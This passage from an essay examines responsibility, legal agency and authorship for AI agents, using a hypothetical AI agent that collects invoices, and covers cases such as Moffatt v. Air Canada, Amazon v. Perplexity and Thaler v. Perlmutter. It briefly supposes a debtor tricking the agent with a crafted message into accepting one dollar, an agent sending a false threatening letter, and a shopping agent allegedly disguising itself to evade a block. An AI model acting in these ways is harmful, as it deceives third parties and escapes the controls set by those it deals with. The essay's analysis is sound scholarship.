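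If the finding applies to AI agents, Ana's customers might punish her less for a letter sent by an AI agent than for the same letter sent by a clerk, which would give her a bad reason to prefer the agent. It is too early to be confident that it does apply, because the study appeared before ChatGPT, and people who use AI agents every day may have become less willing to accept them as an excuse. The study's delegators are better described as avoiding punishment than as ridding themselves of guilt, since a person can escape punishment and still be guilty. An earlier version, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), used the guilt description.

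*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) also found that punishment did not match perceived responsibility. Participants held selfish decision-makers more responsible if they had followed advice from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them more. This is a problem for using punishment to measure responsibility, as Bartling and Fischbacher did. It also suggests that an AI adviser is a weaker excuse than a human one, at least when people judge responsibility. Someone who follows advice still makes the final choice, unlike someone who delegates, so the result is more relevant to Ana if she reads and approves a draft than if the agent sends it by itself.

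People also judge the machine itself. According to *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, earlier research found that people blame a human more than an AI system for the same harm, and see the human's action as more intentional. They tend to shift the blame for the AI's action to its designers. So if Ana's customers blame her less because an AI agent acted for her, they may blame its developer more.

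None of this settles whom people should blame. *Rethinking personhood and agency* distinguishes what people attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute to them, and warns that users may hand over responsibility too quickly, for instance by following a navigation system onto a risky route. An experiment can show that people do this, but not whether they should. Even research on moral standards has this limit. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) compares decisions by humans with decisions delegated to a language model, and its instructions define a "socially appropriate" action as one that most people agree is correct or ethical. A study like this can measure that agreement well, but it can't show whether the shared judgment is right.

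In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, dictators who delegated lost 1.31 points on average if the second player chose the unequal split, but only 0.24 if he chose the equal one. The dictators had made the same decision in both cases and had no control over the second player's choice. Some philosophers think such luck can make a person more blameworthy, while others think it only makes us angrier. The same question arises for Ana. If her agent had happened to send a polite third reminder, nobody would have complained that she hadn't read it, though she would have been just as careless.

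## Does the law treat an AI system as its user's agent?

If the debtor sued over the threatening letter, a court would have to decide whether Ana's firm is legally responsible for it. When a clerk writes such a letter, the court can apply the law of agency, which common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States have developed mostly through court decisions. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of these rules published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, scholars and practising lawyers.

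### Consent, authority and duty

Agency begins when the principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person consents. They need no written contract and don't have to use the word "agent". Ana's clerk became her agent when she asked him to chase unpaid invoices and he agreed.

From then on he can change her legal position within the limits of his authority. His actual authority covers whatever he reasonably believes she wants him to do, based on what she has said and done. His apparent authority covers whatever outsiders reasonably believe he may do, as long as their belief comes from something Ana said or did. By putting him in charge of collections and giving him the firm's letterhead, she signals to outsiders that he may do what people in that job usually do, even if she has privately forbidden some of it.

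The clerk takes on duties in return. He must act "loyally for the principal's benefit" (Restatement, quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*), so he can't accept a secret payment from a debtor in exchange for leniency. He must also work with ordinary care and skill, and stay within his actual authority.

Suppose Ana has told the clerk never to settle an invoice for less than 90 per cent. A debtor claims that part of a $1,000 delivery was faulty, and the clerk settles for $600. If the debtor had no reason to suspect a limit, the settlement binds the firm, because the clerk had apparent authority to make it. But the clerk broke his duty to Ana, who can dismiss him and claim her loss from him. If the debtor knew about the limit, the firm is not bound unless Ana later approves the deal.

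The threatening letter works in a similar way. Ana never authorised a lie, but writing to debtors was the clerk's job. If the lie cost the debtor money and counts as a legal wrong, he can probably claim against the firm even if Ana chose and supervised her clerk carefully. He can also claim against the clerk, who remains liable for his own wrongs. But an English judge said in *Joel v. Morison* (1834) that a master does not answer for a servant who is on "a frolic of his own". A clerk who used his lunch hour to threaten his former landlord would be on a frolic, whereas the clerk who lied to collect Ana's money was still doing her business, though improperly.

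### Electronic agents

Under the Restatement, only a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties, such as a company, can be an agent. This excludes a dog, and it would exclude a computer program even if the program passed some of the philosophers' tests for agency. Wu quotes the Restatement's conclusion that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program fails, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other instrument had failed.

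The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to make contracts. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. A business therefore can't escape a bad deal by arguing that its computer made it and no human agreed.

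Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent under the common law. The drafters' official comment describes it as a tool with no will of its own, whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and suggested that courts could adapt the definition when such programs arrived.

If Ana's AI agent settles the disputed invoice for $600, the debtor can probably hold her to the deal, just as he could if the clerk had made it. But the law doesn't give her the claim against the software that she would have against the clerk for the missing money, and the developer's terms may prevent her from recovering it from the developer.

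The instrumental view could also be harder on Ana than agency law. A debtor might write a message that tricks the AI agent into accepting one dollar. If a clerk agreed to this, Ana could argue that nobody would reasonably think he had the authority. The instrumental view treats the AI agent as a tool, which has no authority to exceed, so she would need a different argument, perhaps that the debtor knew the offer was a mistake.

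When someone argues that an automated trade was a mistake, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a trading platform. The majority looked at what the programmer had known, partly because the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), and upheld the trades. This approach is difficult to apply to a language model, because no programmer wrote a rule about Ana's invoices. The law firm Shumaker expects the same difficulty with any statute that depends on what somebody "knows" or "intends".

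### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt flew, applied for the reduction and got nothing, so he took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

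Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held in 2024 that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

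Air Canada's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been an agent, because a principal is generally liable for what an agent tells customers while doing its job. Air Canada could have avoided liability only if the chatbot had been something like a third party with no connection to the airline.

The choice between tool and agent matters more when a business has been careful than when it is itself at fault, as Rivers found Air Canada was. If Ana had tested her software thoroughly before it sent a false threat, the debtor might be unable to show that she had been careless. He would not need to show this if a clerk had written the letter. So a person who receives a false statement from a careful firm's software may have a weaker claim than one who receives the same statement from its employee.

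The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but California lawmakers have taken a similar approach. Since January 2026, a state statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took proper care or that something else caused the harm. Few governments have written rules specifically for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one dedicated framework, which Singapore published in January 2026 as guidance rather than a statute.

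### May a user's AI agent go where the user may go?

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional "Assistant" that can log into a user's Amazon account and shop for them. In its October 2025 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly intruding into its store and told the company to stop. Amazon sued the following month.

The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. The shopper is allowed into her own account, but Amazon argued that her permission did not cover Perplexity.

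Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that accessed Facebook accounts with their users' consent. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a platform can revoke such a company's access even if users shared their passwords willingly. On this view, Amazon may block Perplexity even when it acts for a shopper, just as a shopkeeper may turn away a friend the shopper sends.

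Judge Maxine Chesney accepted this argument in March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News, and ordered it to stop. At the hearing, though, she said that people "ought to be allowed to bring these kinds of shopping assistants in" and that she was "kind of stuck" with a broad statute, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Higher-court stays kept her order from taking effect.

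Perplexity replied that its users, not the company, had accessed Amazon's store. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at the checkout. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports Amazon's response that Perplexity's servers steer the Assistant around the store. Amazon argued that Perplexity therefore can't deny accessing it, just as the sender of a mail bomb can't blame the postman.

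The mail-bomb comparison doesn't fit very well, because the postman is an innocent agent who doesn't know what he is delivering, while the Comet user asked the Assistant to shop. The Safari comparison also has a weakness, because Safari doesn't choose the product. Amazon also alleges that the software disguised itself after Amazon tried to block it, which a user might not know about.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, sided with Perplexity. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes this passage and welcomes the decision.

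If the Assistant is a tool, the person who used it to enter Amazon's site could still be either the shopper or Perplexity, because the statute also covers companies. The judges chose the shopper because of how the software worked, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser displays, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's.

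The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary users into criminals for asking for help with their shopping. They stressed that they were not setting general rules for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs).

Many AI agents now run on their developers' computers, and the judges did not say who enters a website in that case. Oddly, a shopper could give the same instruction to an agent on her own computer and to one on a developer's, and count as the visitor with the first but perhaps not with the second, though she would notice no difference.

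Wu proposes that courts ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, they should presume that the company behind the agent shares her permission to enter. The presumption would fail if the company used her session for a project of its own. This test borrows the idea of a frolic from agency law but applies it to the company, because a program can't hold or exceed authority. It seems better than a test based on where the servers are, but it will be difficult to apply when an agent buys the user's toaster and collects prices for its developer on the same visit. Amazon can't see what the user asked for, as Wu concedes, but it can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain more evidence during a lawsuit.

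Being a tool helped the Assistant get in, because a browser goes wherever its user goes, while a human friend might need the shopkeeper's permission. The same reasoning makes the user more exposed, because if she is the one entering the store, she may also be the one breaking its rules. The judges said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves Perplexity's users. Amazon's terms allow it to close their accounts, but Wu found no sign in the court record that it had done so.

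The parties also disagree about loyalty. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that Amazon objects because AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" in its store. A human buyer who ignored advertisements and found the best product would serve the shopper well. Amazon answers that businesses should be able to decide whether to deal with such services. Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature shops on other retailers' sites, so it has an interest on both sides.

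Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). Later that month, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves relied on contract law rather than hacking law. In the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December. Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August decision depended on how Comet worked on a user's computer, so a version that works differently on a phone might lead to a different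 result.

### Agency law with changes

Several legal scholars think the law on AI should borrow more from agency law. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt combines agency law with economists' work on what goes wrong between principals and agents. Agents usually know more about what they are doing than their principals do. They also have discretion and may not be loyal. These problems also arise with AI agents, so the old rules on authority and loyalty are a good guide to what new rules should cover.

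Kolt himself raises the main objection, which is that the usual ways of controlling an agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on systems that make many decisions very quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret. Ana can promise her clerk a promotion, check some of his letters and dismiss him if he is dishonest. This helps keep him honest because he wants the promotion and doesn't want to lose his job. Developers train AI models with "rewards", but these are numbers used to adjust the model's behaviour, not wages that Ana could threaten to withhold.

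Penalties can still influence the people involved. A developer that has to pay for false threats will train its model to make fewer of them. That is a good reason to make developers liable, but such liability departs from the usual pattern of agency law, in which the agent personally has something to lose.

The developer also complicates the relationship. Krook describes the developer as "a third person in the room", because its instructions run in the background and limit what the user can get the system to do. Ana's clerk took orders only from her, but her AI agent also follows the developer's instructions, which she may not have seen.

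Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal arrangements, including ways to make AI agents' activities visible. Part of Amazon's complaint about Muse fits this proposal, since the company says the assistant does not identify itself while browsing. Courts could also borrow one rule from agency law and make users liable for an AI agent's wrongs as employers are for an employee's, without treating the software as if it owed anyone loyalty. The debtor would then have the same claim against Ana, even if she had been careful, whether a person or an AI system had written the letter. She could fairly object that she would be liable for a failure she couldn't have prevented, but employers already accept that risk when they hire people.

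### Legal duties without legal personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose instead that AI agents should be loyal only within the law, especially in government and other high-stakes settings, and that developers should design them to refuse illegal actions. They worry about AI agents that are too loyal. A human employee may refuse a criminal order, but an AI "henchman" might carry it out for anyone who controlled it.

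To support this, they propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. At present, when a statute forbids a person to do something, it is unclear what counts as a breach by software. If the duty applied to the AI agent itself, a court or regulator could find that its conduct was unlawful, and developers would have a standard to design for.

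A duty normally gives somebody a reason to behave, and gives others a claim against him if he doesn't. An AI system's duty may do neither if the system has nothing to lose by breaking it. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal relies on training to produce the good behaviour and on people to bear the consequences when that fails. Lawmakers could therefore get much the same result by requiring companies to build systems that act as a law-abiding person would. The separate duty may still be useful as a standard, but it doesn't give the debtor anyone new to sue.

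The clerk also owed more than obedience to the law. American law forbids debt collectors to threaten legal action they don't intend to take, but the statute mainly covers people who collect consumer debts for someone else, so it probably wouldn't apply to Ana, who is collecting her own firm's money. General rules against fraud might apply, depending on what the letter led the debtor to do. A law-following agent would have to work all this out, and it might sometimes conclude that a misleading letter was legal.

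### Limited legal personhood

A more radical option is to make some AI systems legal persons for limited purposes, such as holding money and paying compensation. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has looked to Roman law for a model. A Roman slave was not a legal person, but a master could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for him to trade with. People who dealt with the slave could usually claim against the master up to the value of the fund. An AI agent with a fund of its own could likewise compensate people it harmed.

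This would help the debtor most if he couldn't find out who was running the agent, but the fund would also protect the person running it. A developer could give a risky agent a small fund and tell its victims to claim from that. Joanna Bryson, who opposes treating robots as anything but property, warned with two legal scholars in 2017 that people could use artificial persons to escape liability in this way. Lawmakers could require a large fund and keep the developer liable for the rest, but compulsory insurance would achieve the same thing without creating a new kind of person.

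Penalties are again a problem, because even if an AI system had a fund to pay them from, emptying the fund would not necessarily change how the system behaves. Krook finds it unsatisfying, for practical reasons, to hold AI agents themselves responsible for crimes.

Defenders of personhood can answer that the law might introduce it in stages. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual. A minor can already act as someone's agent in law, so the middle stage would not require full responsibility. But the legal status of minors rests on the expectation that children will grow into their duties, and nobody knows whether AI agents will develop in the same way. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI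 systems as legal persons.

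## Who is the author of what a machine produces for someone?

Suppose Ana's AI agent had written a third payment reminder so tactful that the customer paid the same day and called to compliment her on it. Ana would probably feel awkward accepting the compliment, since she hadn't written the letter or even read it. But if the letter had contained a wrong figure, she would still have had to correct it.

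When we call someone the author of a letter, a painting or a proof, we usually mean three things at once. She is its source, because its content came from her choices. She deserves credit for what is good about it. She also answers for it, so other people can ask her to explain it and put its mistakes right. These normally go together when a person writes her own letters, which is why we seldom bother to separate them. (Who sent a letter is a different question, since Ana's firm can send a threat that nobody there composed.)

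### Ghostwriters, studio assistants and cameras

People were dividing up authorship long before AI. When a retired footballer hires a ghostwriter for his memoirs, he supplies the stories and the ghostwriter writes the sentences. Readers who admire the prose will praise the footballer, although the ghostwriter deserves the credit. If the book defames a former teammate, the footballer will have to answer for it because he put his name on the cover, and the ghostwriter may have to as well.

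In a painter's workshop, an assistant might paint the sky from the master's sketch. The assistant deserves credit for a good sky even if nobody remembers his name, but the buyer will complain to the master if the paint flakes off.

A camera also contributes much that its user did not choose, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. In 1884 the US Supreme Court considered whether the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde or had merely operated a machine that copied what was in front of it. The court held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

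| | Source | Who deserves credit | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten memoir | The footballer for the stories, the ghostwriter for the wording | Each for his own part | The footballer, perhaps also the ghostwriter |
| Workshop painting | The master for the design, the assistant for the sky | Each for his own part | The master |
| Photograph | The photographer, with details the camera recorded | The photographer | The photographer |
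| AI agent's letter | Ana for the purpose, the AI system for the wording | Ana for very little, and perhaps nobody for the wording | Ana |

The AI agent does a ghostwriter's work but has no better claim to credit than a camera. If a ghostwriter finds the perfect phrase, he deserves the praise, not the footballer. If Ana's agent finds it, Ana doesn't deserve the praise, and perhaps nobody else does either. The developer deserves credit for building a system that writes well, but the developer didn't write this letter. The people whose writing trained the model also helped, mostly without knowing it, and no one could say which of them the phrase came from.

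How far a user is the source of the output also depends on how she works. The essay *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* classifies people's relations with machines instead of the machines themselves. A mechanic who restores old cars understands how each part works and gets his results through skill, so his car is an instrument for him. Most drivers treat their car as a device, which gives them what they want with little effort and without their needing to understand how it works. A novelist who rewrites every sentence a language model offers is closer to the mechanic, while Ana, who typed one instruction, is closer to the ordinary driver. The essay also warns against using AI as a surrogate for oneself in writing, because writing develops attention and understanding. That seems a good reason to write one's own letter to a grieving friend, but a weak reason to write one's own invoice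 reminders.

### Copyright and the source of a work

Under copyright law, authorship depends mostly on who the source of a work was. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether that source could be a machine by applying to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" with the US Copyright Office. According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic*, he listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner. The Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

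The American copyright statute does not define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* points out, so the judges looked at its other provisions on authors. Copyright normally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years. An author's widow and children can inherit certain rights, and an owner must sign a document to transfer the copyright. Since a machine has no lifetime in this sense, no family and no signature, the judges concluded that the statute assumes a human author.

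Thaler also relied on the rule that an employer counts as the author of what employees produce in their jobs. He was trying to treat the machine as a surrogate whose work belongs to its principal. The court replied that a human being must have created the work. A firm can count as the author of a brochure its clerk wrote because the clerk is human. Thaler also argued that he was the real author, since he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it.

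On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear his appeal, Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The ruling stands, but the justices could still take up the question in another case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

The decision concerns what the statute means, not whether a machine can be the source of a picture, and nobody in the case denied that the Creativity Machine had produced this one. Under the decision, the picture has no author in American law, so anyone may copy it. Thaler could not own the copyright, but another artist could still have sued him for selling prints if the picture had too closely resembled that artist's painting.

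Thaler's case was extreme because he had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed. Most people who make pictures with AI at least write a prompt, and the Office considered prompts in a January 2025 report. It concluded that with the systems then generally available, prompts alone do not make someone an author. Copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and the Office regards prompts as instructions that mostly convey ideas. To illustrate, it asked a system for a picture of a cat in a robe and spectacles, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed or pose, so the system filled these in. The user was like someone who commissions a portrait and tells the artist what she would like.

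In the US Copyright Office's view, prompting again and again doesn't strengthen a user's claim to authorship, because it gives her more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. The Office had already applied this reasoning in 2023 to Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture. But people keep the copyright in anything of their own that remains visible in the result, such as a drawing they fed into the system. They can also protect their changes to the output and their arrangement of it, as long as these are creative enough.

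One might object that the Office asks too much, since Jackson Pollock was the author of his paintings even though he did not decide where every drop of paint would land. The Office replies that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the movements of his own arm. This reply is convincing for a user who types one sentence, but less convincing for Allen, whose hundreds of corrections presumably brought the picture closer to what he had in mind. Even if the Office is right about Allen, he may deserve some credit for patience and taste. Copyright does not reward effort as such, so a refusal to register a picture doesn't settle whether its maker did anything admirable.

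### Why journals refuse AI authors

Soon after ChatGPT was released, several papers listed it as an author, and scientific journals had to decide whether to allow this. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A language model might meet the first two requirements, but the committee excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

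The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, reached the same conclusion in 2023. It added that an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Both bodies want human authors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for what the AI produced.

Journals publish papers by authors who died before publication, but unlike an AI system, those authors could once answer for their work and probably risked their reputations on it. Their colleagues also know what they stood for and can speak for them.

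A better objection is that a list of authors also distributes credit. Universities hire and promote people partly by counting their papers, and a reader who sees only human names will assume that those people had the ideas. A rule that only those who can answer for the work may be listed will sometimes leave out the main source of a finding. Disclosure can correct this if it is specific, since a note that the authors "used AI" could mean that a model corrected the punctuation or that it found the result.

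### Achievement gaps

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation can produce good results that are nobody's achievement. They present this as the reverse of a responsibility gap. To achieve something, a person must bring about a valuable result by her own skill or effort. A chess player who wins with a computer's moves hasn't achieved a win. Danaher and Nyholm worry that, because achievement helps make work meaningful, workers may lose something even if they keep their jobs and the results improve.

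One reply is that people can still achieve things, but through different skills. Photography made producing a likeness less impressive, but it gave people new ways to be good at making pictures. Someone who works with AI could likewise excel at choosing problems, judging answers and noticing when something is wrong. This will be true of some jobs. But the people who became photographers were often not the painters who had lost their customers, and approving 400 letters a day takes less skill than writing a single good letter.

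Another reply is that the results matter more. A patient who recovers will not mind that no scientist earned the credit for her drug, and she is right not to. Danaher and Nyholm can agree, because their claim is about the scientist, who may have wanted to find the drug herself.

Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Danaher and Nyholm, applied similar reasoning to language models in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023). They argue that a user can be fully to blame for a bad result caused by her carelessness or malice, but usually deserves less credit for a good result than if she had produced it herself. For example, Ana shows little skill when her agent writes a charming letter, but she can be blamed for failing to check a false one.

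This is fair to Ana because credit and blame have different conditions. She deserves credit for a good letter only if she did something well, but she can be blamed for a bad one just for failing to do something she should have done. The same difference existed before AI. A café owner who buys in his cakes gets little credit for how they taste, but he is to blame if he leaves them out in the sun and his customers fall ill.

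The asymmetry is clearer for answering than for blame, since Ana has to answer for a false letter even when she isn't at fault. She can reduce the asymmetry by contributing more. If she gives the agent a detailed account of the customer's troubles, rejects three drafts and rewrites the fourth, a good letter is partly her achievement.

### The enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. The scientists gave the AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to search databases of gene sequences for interesting new ones. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026),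 about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, reduced more than 200,000 enzymes to 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on the best 20. One agent noticed a long series of repeated DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that attack bacteria. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Laboratory tests by human scientists then showed that the virus copies the repeats into RNA during an infection, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

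Anthropic's paper assigns authorship much as the journal rules would. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues credit Claude with identifying the enzyme family by examining its DNA directly. All six authors are people at the company, and two of them give addresses for questions. A doctoral student who had spotted the repeats would have expected to be listed as an author.

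The six authors earned credit for designing the search and for the laboratory work. But the more autonomous their agents were, the less credit they can claim for noticing the repeats. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, thinks they are too modest about the human contribution. He notes that four of the six are senior molecular biologists, and says such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

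A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes, which they called "jumbotrons", for four years. They had not published their findings, but they had used Claude regularly and shared drafts of his dissertation and a paper with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives his account some support. The reporters saw messages and figures documenting his research, and a bioengineer in San Francisco said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. A 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes also names Mestre as a co-inventor.

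Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers identified the reverse transcriptase. It says Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and a partner protein as parts of one system. Mestre says his group had done that more than a year earlier. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them.

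Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that the company used it. He has suggested two explanations. One is that information about his research reached the model during training, which would make him an unacknowledged source of Anthropic's finding. The other, which he considers more plausible, is that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. In that case, some of Claude's credit should go to Anthropic's scientists, and Mestre would simply have made the finding first. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that the company used his unpublished work.

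Yoon and colleagues cite the records of Claude's session as evidence that it noticed the repeats. The records are good evidence of what the agent did during the search, but they can't show what had prepared it to find that pattern interesting. A student who had read Mestre's dissertation might also have noticed the repeats herself. Yoon and colleagues also report that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA, which would fit a general ability to spot repeats. That helps their case somewhat, but outsiders would need the prompts and information about the training data to settle the matter.

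Anthropic therefore has to answer whether Mestre's draft was in Claude's training data, as well as whether the biology is correct. If a rival scientist announced the same finding, Mestre could ask her whether she had seen his draft, and she would risk her career by lying. He can ask Claude, but a model cannot reliably report what was in its training data. Only the company can check, and so far it has answered with a short denial. The scientists posted their paper on a public server on 11 October, before peer review.

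The dispute has since spread to another result. In November Anthropic reported that Claude had helped show that proteins from bacteria and viruses can form "vaults", hollow structures that biologists already knew from animal and plant cells. Claude searched 15 billion proteins and helped choose 44 genes to test, and seven of the resulting proteins formed vault-like particles. Mestre said that he had been using Claude to develop software for modelling how similar proteins assemble, and that he found the overlap suspicious, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses. A second overlap adds to the suspicion, but Mestre works on several of the topics that interest Anthropic's biologists, so some overlap would not be surprising.

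Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults in 1986 and had recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belonged to Claude and how much to Anthropic's enormous resources. Human discoveries also have to be paid for, but we credit the astronomer rather than whoever bought the telescope, because the astronomer contributed something that money alone wouldn't have. It is hard to judge whether Claude did so until a group with less money tries the same search.

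### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, presented as full or partial solutions to open problems in 372 groups. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid chatbot.

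The model produced most of this text, but where the problems came from is less clear. Mathematicians earn credit for asking good questions as well as for answering them. Some who looked at the manuscripts doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of the more specialised questions, and suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company also did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had.

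In October 2025 an OpenAI manager embarrassed the company by falsely announcing that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had located existing solutions in the literature. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but whoever wrote the proof deserves the credit for it.

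A dispute like Mestre's concerns OpenAI's claim in September that a model had solved a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on it, alleged that the company had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

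OpenAI's staff deserve credit for building a model that can do this kind of work, but most of them could not have proved these theorems, and some may not be able to follow the proofs. Even a brilliant proof may be nobody's achievement in Danaher and Nyholm's sense. The mathematicians whose methods it uses have a claim to part of the credit, as they would if a person had written it, and they depend on accurate citations to get it. Opinions of the writing vary. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the texts AI slop and another who found that the ones he read cited other authors better than before.

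OpenAI has had to answer for errors from the start. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. It withdrew the three because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's account credits outside experts with finding the error.

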